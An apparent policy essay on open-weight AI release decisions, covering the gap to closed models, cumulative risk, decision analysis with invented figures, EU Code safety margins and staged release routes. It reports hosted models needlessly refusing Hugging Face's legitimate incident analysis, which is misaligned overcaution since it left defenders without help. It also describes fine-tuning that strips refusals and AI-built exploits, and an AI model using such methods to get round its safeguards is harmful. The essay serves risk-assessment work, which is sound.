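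The same card also shows Inkling ahead of the open-weight MiMo V2.5 on one audio test, 56.6% to 30.4%. Audio understanding could make harmful help easier to use, though it is not dangerous in itself. A comparison limited to biology and hacking scores would miss this difference.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For a company with a model at the closed frontier, marginal risk depends heavily on how far behind the best open alternatives are. Researchers usually express this gap as the number of months since a closed model reached the level that an open model has reached now.

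Epoch AI estimates the overall gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. Eight points is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's cybersecurity capabilities soon after the model's release in June 2026. On narrow tasks, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but on longer simulated attacks it performed only as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

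| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

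Results vary partly because tests measure different abilities. A long attack requires a model to keep track of many steps and recover from mistakes, so a model can do well on short tasks and still fall behind on the complete attack.

The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on those with private questions, but by four to six months on those with public ones. Some developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Private tests, however, may overstate the gap, because testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the original.

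The estimates also depend on when they are made. The AISI figures measure the months between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the closed models it matched. Closed models kept improving after June, so open models would have fallen further behind until another strong one appeared. An average over several months smooths out these changes.

These differences make the trend hard to determine. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from an earlier range of six to ten months, while Epoch AI's overall average gap rose from three months to four.

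All of these estimates are based on past gaps, so they do not show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. A four-month lag matters much more just after a jump like that than when progress is slow.

A developer also cannot use an overall average to estimate the gap in one dangerous subject. A model four months behind overall could be level with the frontier in chemistry and a year behind in hacking, depending on its training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss was close to other open models on most biology tests but clearly ahead at finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. None of the estimates in the table covers biology. A developer worried about a particular harm has to run the relevant tests on the existing models that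 are most capable in that area, which may not be the best models overall.

Trailing the frontier does not make a model safe either. Tse and colleagues recommend basing scrutiny on how a model compares with closed models: the most intensive testing and outside audits for models beyond the closed frontier, standard tests for models level with it, and lighter checks for those well below. This saves effort on weak models, but when the frontier moves quickly, a model well behind it can still be more dangerous than any earlier open model. Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, which produced the Firefox exploits, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity.

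### When someone else will release anyway

A developer may argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because someone else will soon publish one as good. The argument is sound if an equivalent model is already public. It can also hold for a future model if the other developer will publish it regardless of what anyone else does. That model must also be as capable at the harmful task in question and as easy to obtain and run.

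Even then, publishing first adds the harm that occurs before the rival's release. Suppose a release would add one unit of expected harm a month until an equivalent appears, and the developer looks two years ahead. If a rival is certain to release in six months, publishing now adds six units. If there is an 80% chance that the rival releases then and a 20% chance that nobody does within the two years, the expected addition is

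0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 24 = 9.6 units

Half of that total comes from the one-in-five chance that the forecast is wrong. A developer that treats a likely release as certain can therefore greatly underestimate its own contribution.

The 80% must also be the chance that the rival releases *if this developer holds back*, because a decision to wait might make the rival more cautious. If waiting reduced the chance to 50%, the expected addition from publishing would rise to 15 units.

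The argument becomes circular when two companies use it about each other. If both have equally capable unreleased models, each might release its own because it expects the other to. Both forecasts then come true, but only because the companies acted on them. Each calculates that its own release added almost no harm, although together they are responsible for all of the added harm.

A reviewer can ask whether a rival would still release a similar model if it learned that the developer had decided to wait. A firm release date or a long record of publishing similar models is some evidence that it would. A general belief that "the technology is coming" is not evidence of this, because the belief may rest on the expectation that companies like the developer will publish.

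A release can also help the rival produce its model sooner. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that other developers can build on them with less computing power, money and time. If the rival would build its model on the published weights, the developer cannot assume that model would have appeared anyway.

### What a few months' delay is worth

A delay prevents the harm the model would have done in the meantime, and may also reduce later harm if defenders use the time. If we ignore rivals and again suppose that publishing the weights adds one unit of expected harm a month over two years, waiting six months prevents six units. If defenders use those six months to make improvements they would not otherwise have made, and these halve the later harm, the delay prevents another nine units over the remaining 18 months.

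The case for a short delay is clearest in cybersecurity, because defenders with early access to a strong model can look for and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get the same help. Timing mattered in the Firefox test, where GLM-5.3 exploited flaws for which fixes existed but had not reached users. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

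People disagree about how well defenders use such time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. If he is right, a few months will help browser makers and large technology companies more than hospitals, many of which will still be running old software when the delay ends.

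In biology, less can change in a few months, because measures such as checking orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment can take years to put in place. A delay still removes several months of exposure, but it will not make the eventual release much safer unless such measures are already nearly in place.

Thinking Machines notes that people build defences by working with capable models, so a developer that gives nobody access also delays defenders. The company favours widening access in stages, quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. A developer that delays release should therefore say what it expects defenders to do in that time and how they will get access to the model. Otherwise, the only benefit it can claim for the delay is the harm avoided while it lasts.

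### How small increases accumulate

Comparing each release with what is already available can approve a long series of releases that nobody would have approved as a whole. Suppose each of ten models adds 5% to the risk that existed just before its release. After all ten, the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times its original level, an increase of 63%. If the rule allows any release that adds less than 10%, all ten pass. A fifteenth would take the risk to more than double its starting level, and it would pass too.

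Ten companies could each publish one of the ten models. Each would compare its model with the previous one and truthfully report a small difference, and no company would be responsible for the total difference.

Tests may not detect the increase in capability from one release to the next. If one model answers 60% of 300 questions correctly and the next answers 63%, the difference could easily be due to chance. The second developer would report no significant increase over existing models, and so might the third and the fourth. Developers should therefore sometimes compare a new model with one from several releases earlier, where the difference is large enough to measure.

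The 63% figure holds only if defences stay the same. The risk would stay roughly level if defenders reduced it by about 5% between releases. Tse and colleagues make the acceptable level of capability depend partly on how well society can withstand harm, and they recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. A series of small increases in risk is tolerable only if defences have improved, so someone has to measure whether they have.

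### Fixed baselines and ceilings

One remedy is to compare every new model with the tools available on a fixed date. If the limit were 20% above the original level, the fourth release in the example would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 21.6%. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is similarly based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

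A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, becomes less realistic each year. A new model might help someone far more than those tools did but no more than last month's open models. Comparing the model with the fixed baseline shows how far the total risk has risen, and comparing it with current models shows how much of that rise this release would cause. A developer can report both comparisons with little extra work because it needs to test the new model only once.

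Another remedy is an absolute ceiling, a level of dangerous capability or total risk above which no developer may publish weights, whatever other models are available. Tse and colleagues use red lines of this kind, while DeepSeek defines its risk levels relative to other models. A ceiling stops risk from accumulating, but total risk is harder to estimate than the difference in risk between two models, and people will disagree about how much to accept.

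Both remedies can penalise a careful developer. Suppose nine companies have published models that together bring the risk up to the ceiling, and a tenth has a model no more dangerous than theirs. If the tenth respects the ceiling, it prevents almost no harm and loses users to the companies that published first, whose safeguards may be worse.

The objection is strong against a ceiling that only one company observes. An exception could answer much of it by letting a developer publish a model above the ceiling if an equivalent was already available for download and had performed as well on the same dangerous tasks after the same modifications. Careful developers could use the exception to match what was already public but not to go further, so a model 5% more dangerous than the existing one would not qualify. A developer also could not rely on a forecast that a rival would release an equivalent.

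This would still let the least careful company set the level for everyone else, because once it published a model above the ceiling, the others could follow. Only a ceiling that binds every developer would prevent that first release.

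## Turning uncertain evidence into a decision

A developer that has tested a model, attacked its safeguards and compared it with other models still has only estimates, many with wide ranges. It has to choose between publishing the weights, hosting the model and withholding it, though it can postpone the choice while it gathers more evidence.

### Why waiting can have value

Economists worked out the value of postponing an irreversible choice by studying projects that permanently change the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) did this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. Fisher (1997) simplified the argument to two time periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

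In Fisher's version, a landowner can develop a tract now or leave it alone. Developed land stays developed. An owner who leaves it alone finds out, at the start of the second period, what the land is worth developed (*D*) and preserved (*P*), and then chooses. The gain from being able to choose later is

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result for an owner who learns the values and then picks the better use. The second is the result for an owner who ignores the coming information and picks whichever use looks better on average today. The difference can't be negative, because an informed owner can always make the choice they would have made anyway. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

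Publishing a model's weights is like developing the land, because an AI developer that waits can still publish later. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, notes that waiting has this kind of value only if there is also a chance to learn more. A release can never be undone and its effects are nearly always uncertain, so the case for waiting usually depends on whether the developer will learn anything in the meantime.

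If people would benefit greatly from having the weights now, those benefits can exceed the option value of waiting. Fisher's owner must also choose between developing all of the land and none of it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions change when the owner can develop part of the land. An AI developer is in that position because it can host a model and collect some of the benefits while it waits.

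### When waiting gains nothing

Fisher points out that postponing a decision helps only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A developer that wants more time should therefore be able to say what evidence it expects, when that evidence will arrive, and which result would change its mind. For example, a developer doesn't need to wait for an outside team to try to break a safeguard if it would host the model whatever the team found.

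Delaying release can also do harm if it holds back defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. A criminal group or state agency that cannot download an AI model may steal it, train another model on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders with little money often cannot do any of these things.

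Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute. Releasing the weights then adds, after *t* years,

added capability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and λ is the rate at which the group would have found a substitute. In Commey's illustrative figures, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year a release has added 39% of its usefulness to the attackers and 50% to the defenders.

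The result reverses if defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and attackers find them slowly (λ = 0.2), because the release then adds 82% for attackers and 22% for defenders. Attackers can also gain more even when they find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey's model has a third group, opportunistic misusers, who have almost no other way to get such an AI model, so a release gives them nearly all of its usefulness. The argument about delay is therefore strongest when the main worry is a well-equipped attacker, and much weaker when the worry is many people who would use a dangerous model only if it were easy to get.

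### An illustrative decision

The following numbers are invented to show how the estimates fit together. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model can give serious help with a catastrophic crime, and a 50% chance that the safeguard in the weights fails if so. The chance that the release would be dangerous is

*p* = 10% × 50% = 5%

Publishing the weights brings benefits worth 10 units, but causes a loss of 300 if the model is dangerous. Hosting the model brings benefits of 4 and causes a loss of only 15 if it is dangerous, because the developer can detect misuse and respond. Withholding the model brings neither benefit nor loss. The losses count only harm beyond what existing models already make possible.

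| Choice | Result if the model is safe | Result if it is dangerous | Expected value at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 10 | −290 | 10 − 300 × 0.05 = −5 |
| Host the model | 4 | −11 | 4 − 15 × 0.05 = 3.25 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hosting is the best choice even though the model is probably safe. Publishing is better than hosting only if

10 − 300*p* > 4 − 15*p*, so *p* < 6 ÷ 285 ≈ 2.1%

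The developer only needs enough evidence to judge whether *p* is above or below 2.1%, which is easier than estimating *p* exactly.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the developer can run one more test before deciding. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of dangerous models, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it passes 90% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is

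(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

This is below 2.1%, so the developer should publish. The table shows how the answer changes if the test is weaker, or if the developer gives the safeguard no credit and so starts from 10%. Specificity is 90% throughout.

| Starting *p* | Sensitivity of the test | *p* after a clean result | Best choice after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.2% | Publish |
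| 5% | 50% | 2.8% | Host |
| 10%, no credit for the safeguard | 80% | 2.4% | Host |

A clean result from the weaker test doesn't justify publishing the weights. With a starting *p* of 5%, a clean result is enough only if the test's sensitivity is at least 63%, or at least 83% if the safeguard is given no credit. Developers usually report what a model scored, but they seldom estimate how often their tests would miss a dangerous model, and the decision depends on that estimate.

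The model has a 13.5% chance of failing the stronger test. If it fails, it is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, because safe models are much more common in the example and account for 70% of failures. But the chance of danger is then about 30%, which is high enough to give hosting a slightly negative value (−0.44), so the developer should withhold the model until it has investigated.

If the developer runs the test and follows the result, it publishes 86.5% of the time and withholds otherwise. The expected value is

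0.865 × 10 − 300 × 0.01 = 5.65

where 0.01 is the chance that the model is dangerous and passes. Without the test, the best available value was 3.25, so the test is worth 2.40. This is the option value from Fisher's formula, applied to a model release. The weaker test is worth nothing, because the developer would host the model whichever result it got.

The 2.40 does not account for delay. Suppose the benefits and losses build up evenly over two years, and the developer keeps the model private during the test. Each month of testing then subtracts about 0.24, so the test is worth running if it takes less than about ten months. If the developer hosts the model during the test, the developer still collects the hosted benefits, so each month subtracts much less.

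### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody has measured the 10% or the 50%, and no developer has records of enough similar releases to calculate them. An expert who puts the chance that the model is capable at 5% and the chance that the safeguard fails at 20% gets a *p* of 1% and would publish the weights. Another who puts them at 10% and 80% gets 8% and would host the model instead.

Running the stronger test could settle this disagreement, and would probably achieve more than further argument about the starting figures. If the result is clean, the first expert's *p* falls to 0.2% and the second's to 1.9%, so both would publish.

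The size of the loss is even harder to estimate. At a *p* of 5%, anyone who estimated the loss from a dangerous release at less than 135 units, rather than 300, would publish without any test. A developer that wants to release its model could therefore justify skipping the test by lowering that estimate, which nobody can check. It should write down its figures before it sees the test results, and show how much each would have to change to alter the decision.

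Commey's results show how much invented inputs can matter. With the starting figures, the best of four policies is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years before publishing it. Publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then publishing with minimal restrictions. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them, compared with 7.7% when the inputs varied over narrower ranges and 32.3% over wider ones. Commey makes clear that these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges the analyst picks.

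Someone who judges that a model is safe enough to release has implicitly decided that the danger is unlikely enough to accept, even if they distrust the numbers and rely on experience instead. Writing the figures down lets a reviewer see that decision and dispute it.

### Errors that estimates and tests share

The developer multiplied 10% by 50% to get 5%. That is correct only if 50% is the chance that the safeguard fails *in a capable model*. A safeguard might hold in tests on a weak model and fail in a capable one, or the same team might have underestimated both risks for the same reason. If the safeguard would fail in 90% of capable models, *p* is 9%, and a clean result from the stronger test lowers it only to about 2.2%, so the developer should host the model.

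The same problem arises when a developer runs several tests. Suppose the developer does not count on the safeguard, so that *p* is 2.4% after one clean result, and then runs a second test with the same accuracy. If the two tests' errors are independent, a second clean result lowers *p* to about 0.5% and the developer can release the weights. If both tests always err on the same models, the second adds no information and *p* stays at 2.4%.

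Real tests are likely to be only partly independent. Two teams that fine-tune a model with similar data and software will tend to miss the same abilities, and a model that recognises one test may well recognise another. Tests of safeguards can also share errors, for instance if fine-tuning is the only attack they include.

A developer learns more from an additional test if it could fail for different reasons than the earlier ones, because five clean results from variations on the same method may provide little more evidence than one. For example, the developer could examine the model's internal states after a fine-tuning study, or give the weights to an outside team without telling them which methods its own staff used.

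### Catastrophic outcomes

The loss of 300 units is itself an average over outcomes that could be mild or terrible. Suppose that a dangerous release usually causes a loss of 300, but in one case in a hundred causes 30,000. The average loss becomes

0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × 30,000 = 597

If the hosted loss stays at 15, because the developer would step in before misuse reached that scale, *p* must be below about 1.0% for publishing to be better than hosting. The clean result from the stronger test left *p* at 1.2%, so it is no longer enough to justify publishing.

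After that clean result, the chance of the 30,000-unit loss is only about one in 9,000. No test on a model could distinguish that from one in 90,000, but the choice between publishing and hosting depends on which is right. Commey avoids the problem by having the analyst supply a value for the severity of rare, irreversible losses. This is honest, but it leaves the analyst with the number that is hardest to estimate.

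Extreme outcomes can dominate the calculation. Anyone can imagine a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every benefit, and the same reasoning would also forbid hosting the model. The developer should therefore include a catastrophe only if it can describe, step by step, how the model would contribute to it and explain why the steps are plausible. It should also consider whether withholding the model could make some catastrophe more likely, for example by leaving defenders without a tool they need.

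### Why the threshold should be lower for open weights

In the example, hosting is better than withholding as long as *p* is below 26.7%, while publishing is better than withholding only if *p* is below 3.3%. The developer can therefore accept a probability of danger eight times as high in a model it hosts as in one it publishes. If the developer uses a capability threshold instead of probabilities, the threshold for open weights has to be lower for the same reason.

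Tse and colleagues base their case for lower thresholds on four dimensions of risk, without assigning numbers.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and who oversees them | People can run it anywhere, including in critical systems, without the developer's controls |
| Threat source | The people, errors and unexpected behaviour that could cause harm | Every kind of misuser gets access at once, and other people's changes add new problems |
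| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | The relevant level is what a well-resourced group could extract through fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders can adapt the model to their own needs, but attackers have it too |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that capacity. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that doesn't. But weights published in one country are available everywhere, so the developer has to consider the countries least able to absorb the risk.

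Resilience also affects the decision in the worked example. If better defences halved the loss from a dangerous release to 150 units, publishing would beat hosting at any *p* below 4.4%. A clean result from even the weaker test would then be enough to favour publishing, because it leaves *p* at 2.8%.

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four dimensions together instead of setting a separate test for each. This is sensible because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But it also makes the judgement hard to check. They offer no scale or formula, so two reviewers could describe all four dimensions the same way and still disagree about whether to publish.

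Tse and colleagues lower the threshold for a model's capability *as released*, partly because someone could fine-tune it to do more. If a developer has already fine-tuned the model for harm and measured the result, lowering the threshold again for that reason would count the same danger twice. The developer still needs a lower threshold than it would use for a hosted model, because the deployment environment and the threat sources differ.

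They also suggest that outsiders who find threats and build defences may make higher thresholds acceptable over time. They warn that the higher threshold for hosted models assumes the hosting company is competent. If a host ignores abuse, its model deserves less of the extra tolerance.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between its estimate of a risk and the level it considers unacceptable. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) calls for such a margin. Companies must first define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing for the margin.

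The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk and to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the effectiveness of the safeguards. It does not set the size of the margin. The table adds a modest allowance for each of these three areas to the worked example.

| Area | Example in the Code | Illustrative allowance | *p* after a clean result |
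|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | | | 1.2% |
| Sources of risk | The model's capabilities improve after the assessment | 12% chance that the model is capable, instead of 10% | 1.4% |
| Assessment | Testers fail to bring out the model's full ability | Sensitivity of 70%, instead of 80% | 1.7% |
| Safeguards | Someone gets around them or switches them off | 60% chance of failure, instead of 50% | 1.4% |
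| All three | | | 2.5% |

The developer could still release the weights after making any one of these allowances, but not after making all three. A developer that checks its assumptions one at a time may therefore think its decision is safer than it is.

One especially useful example in the Code is to take into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that underestimated its last three models could measure by how much and widen the margin for the next one. To do this, it needs to have recorded its predictions and checked them afterward.

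The Code applies to both hosted and open-weight models, but parts of it rely on control that only a host has. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it can respond by, for example, withdrawing or recalling the model. A company that has published the weights cannot do that effectively, so before release it has to set a margin that allows for foreseeable changes. The Code does require safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the model is released, and it lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard.

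Companies that follow the Code must also explain their margins to the EU's AI Office and describe the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, those conditions might include someone finding a much cheaper way to retrain it.

Safety margins can also become too large without anyone intending it. If the teams estimating capability, safeguard failure and harm each double their figures to be safe, and the release committee then halves the limit, the combined margin is sixteenfold. It is better for each team to report its best estimate and range, and for the committee to add the margin once.

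### Expected value, worst cases and fixed limits

So far, the developer in the example has chosen the option with the highest expected value. Other decision rules lead to different choices from the same figures.

| Rule | Before the test | After a clean result from the stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest expected value | Host | Publish |
| Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | Withhold | Withhold |
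| Choose the option with the smallest possible regret | Withhold | Withhold |
| Use the highest *p* that a reasonable expert defends (8%) | Host | Publish |
| Publish only if *p* is below a fixed limit of 1%, and otherwise host | Host | Host |

An expected-value calculation includes benefits as well as harms and changes when the evidence changes, but it gives a precise answer even when the inputs are guesses. It also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a larger chance of a moderate one, which many people reject when the enormous loss would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

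Under the strictest worst-case rule, the developer compares possible losses of 290 from publishing, 11 from hosting and 0 from withholding, so it withholds the model. It would do so even if *p* were one in a million. Only ruling out danger completely could change the decision, and no test can do that. The rule is therefore too strict to guide a developer that intends to release anything.

Regret is the difference between what the developer gets and the best it could have got had it known the truth. The developer's maximum regret is 290 units for publishing, 11 for hosting and 10 for withholding, so withholding wins by one unit. If publishing a safe model brought benefits of 12 units instead of 10, the developer would host. This rule counts the benefits lost by withholding a good model, but it still ignores how likely each outcome is.

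A more practical way to be cautious is to take the highest *p* that a reasonable expert would defend and choose the best option for that figure. In the example, this means starting from the second expert's 8% and publishing only after a clean test. The developer then has to decide which experts are reasonable, but doesn't have to settle on a single probability.

Most company policies use fixed limits that the developer sets in advance, and outsiders can see whether a model exceeded them. This makes it harder for the company to justify a release it already wants. METR (2025) describes a framework for following the EU Code in which the safety margin grows with the uncertainty of the estimates, so a poorly tested model has to stay further below the limit.

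However, a fixed limit does not account for how much good a release would do. In the example, the clean result leaves *p* slightly above the 1% limit, so the developer hosts the model even though publishing it would have been worth 2.7 units more. A limit also does not cover timing. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, criticise company policies for deciding only whether to deploy a model, because a model that passes may still be dangerous and the order in which people get access can matter.

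*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers instead of a single limit, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe in their context. This makes the change in openness less abrupt, but somebody still has to decide what evidence is enough to show that a model is safe.

A developer could combine the rules by setting a fixed limit for catastrophic harms before testing begins, then comparing expected values only for models that stay below it by the required margin. A large commercial benefit could not then justify exceeding the limit, but the developer would still have to consider what people lose when it withholds a model well below it.

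### The case against too much caution

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack is the best-known example of what defenders can lose without open-weight models. The company had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, containing real attack commands and malicious code that hosted models refused to analyse. Commey describes how the team finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence from outside AI providers.

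The hosted models' safeguards worked as designed, but they hindered a defender during an emergency. A false refusal that may seem minor in a test can delay a defender by hours while an attacker may still be inside the network. Any estimate of the value of hosting should account for such delays.

However, GLM-5.2 was already public, so the episode does not show that defenders needed a more capable open model than those already available. Commey also cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, measured how often the hosted models refused, or established how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and preparing a vetted model on one's own machines for work the hosted models refuse.

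Price is another reason to favour open models. Commey cites AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small charity or town council could test its defences far more often at the lowest price, but attackers would pay no more than that either.

Landolt and colleagues explain why attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from access to the same AI system. To fix a flaw, a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for people to install it. An attacker only needs to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or study the patch and attack those who haven't installed it. In their model, giving both sides a better AI system at the same time doesn't help the defender and can leave the defender worse off. Defenders do better when they get the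 stronger system first.

Defenders do not always need open weights. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before Anthropic released the model publicly. Commey suggests two ways to help a team in Hugging Face's position. A provider could offer an emergency mode that relaxes refusals for verified responders and logs what they do, or the responders could use a private copy of a model they have vetted in advance. Both would help large, well-connected organisations most, whereas open weights also reach the maintainer of a small software project whom no provider has thought to include.

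Withholding a model's weights is hardest to justify when the attackers of greatest concern already have an equivalent model, because it does not affect them and may deprive defenders of a tool. But releasing the weights could still help less capable misusers. In Commey's model, release is better only if the gains to defenders and other users outweigh the extra opportunistic misuse and any permanent losses.

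Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold weights. Commey points out that hosting a model brings its developer subscription income, user data and control over products built on the model, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer may therefore exaggerate the danger of open weights. Another may understate it, because an open model can attract outside developers and undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Reviewers should ask for the same quality of evidence from a company that wants to withhold weights as from one that wants to release them.

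The argument that releasing weights helps defenders is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can repair software but cannot by itself supply a vaccine or a stockpile of masks. A single model may be strong in both areas, and releasing its weights makes both capabilities available. If the benefits to cyber defence are large but the biological risk is above the limit, the developer should look for another way to give defenders access to the model.

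## Choosing how and when to release

A developer that decides against publishing a model's weights today can still give defenders, researchers and ordinary users some access to it. It can also publish a weaker version, or publish the full model later. The table compares seven routes, ordered roughly from most closed to most open.

| Route | What the developer learns | Control it keeps | Cost to legitimate users | How it can fail |
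|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | The results of its own tests and its staff's experience | All of it | They get nothing, and defenders cannot prepare | Someone steals the weights, or a rival publishes an equivalent |
| Host it | What people ask for and which jailbreaks work | Filters, accounts and withdrawal | No private copies, and some needless refusals | Users get past the safeguards |
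| Host it with fine-tuning | What people can train it to do with the methods on offer | The same, plus checks on training data | They must upload their data | Harmful training passes the checks |
| Give weights to vetted users | How the model behaves after any change the recipients try | Contracts and the choice of recipients | Small or unknown teams are usually left out | Someone leaks the weights |
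| Publish a smaller or less dangerous version | How outsiders modify that version | Full control of the stronger model only | Weaker performance on some legitimate tasks | Retraining restores the missing ability |
| Publish after a delay | What tests and events show in the meantime | All of it, until publication | Months without the weights | The date arrives with no new evidence |
| Publish now | What people do with the model in public | None over downloaded copies | Mainly the price of hardware | An underestimate of the danger becomes permanent |

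A developer can combine these routes. It might host a model for the public, give the weights to a few research groups and publish a smaller version at the same time.

### Hosting and hosted fine-tuning

Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group, then opening a monitored service to everyone, and possibly publishing the weights later. Anthropic took the first of these steps with Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small number of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare their defences before the public got the model. Security researchers similarly tell software companies about flaws privately and give them time to issue fixes.

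Hosted fine-tuning is a middle option between ordinary hosting and open weights. Customers bring their own data and training methods, while the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which runs a service like this called Tinker, says it captures most of the benefits of openness, though the company has a commercial interest in that claim. But defenders do need to customise models. For example, the team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

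Thinking Machines accepts that someone misusing a model can get more out of it by fine-tuning it than through ordinary requests. The host can check the training data, but even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the host also has to test each customised model before anyone uses it.

Some users cannot accept either kind of hosting. DeepSeek's R1 became popular partly because its licence let companies run and modify it on their own systems. If DeepSeek stops publishing its strongest models, Inc. Russia expects companies that must keep confidential data in-house to turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. DeepSeek would lose those users without reducing the number of open models from other developers.

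### Giving the weights to vetted users

Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal signals, remove its refusals and retrain it in ways that no hosted service offers. Thinking Machines compares this work to crash-testing cars. Giving researchers the weights is the only way, short of publishing them, to let outsiders try the same modifications a misuser could make.

Sharing a model's weights, even with a limited group, creates copies outside the developer's control. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Once weights are public, withdrawing the official copy achieves little. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was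 eventually removed from its official source but still circulates widely.

The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *l* of leaking the weights within a year, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *l*)^*n*

If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. With 200 recipients it is 87%. Nobody knows the true value of *l*, and it will vary with each recipient's security, but a leak can be likely even when every recipient is reliable, if there are enough of them.

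Before giving the weights to anyone, a developer should ask what would happen if they became public. If the result would be unacceptable, a contract is not enough protection. The developer could instead let researchers run experiments on its own machines, with full access to the model's internals but no way to copy the weights. A hidden identifying mark in each recipient's copy might reveal who leaked it, though Tse and colleagues note that such marks are hard to preserve once people can alter the weights.

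### Publishing a less dangerous version

A developer can also publish a version that lacks the most worrying abilities. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, Alibaba and Tencent have both released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. The report does not name the models or explain how the companies reduced these capabilities. The method matters because reductions made by filtering the training data tend to last longer than those made after training.

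Cybersecurity is the hardest area for this approach. If a model has only been trained to refuse to carry out attacks, a little fine-tuning will probably undo that training. Removing the skill itself may make the model a poor tool for defenders, who also need to analyse malicious code and reproduce attacks.

A smaller model is not reliably safer either, as Inkling-Small's programming scores show.

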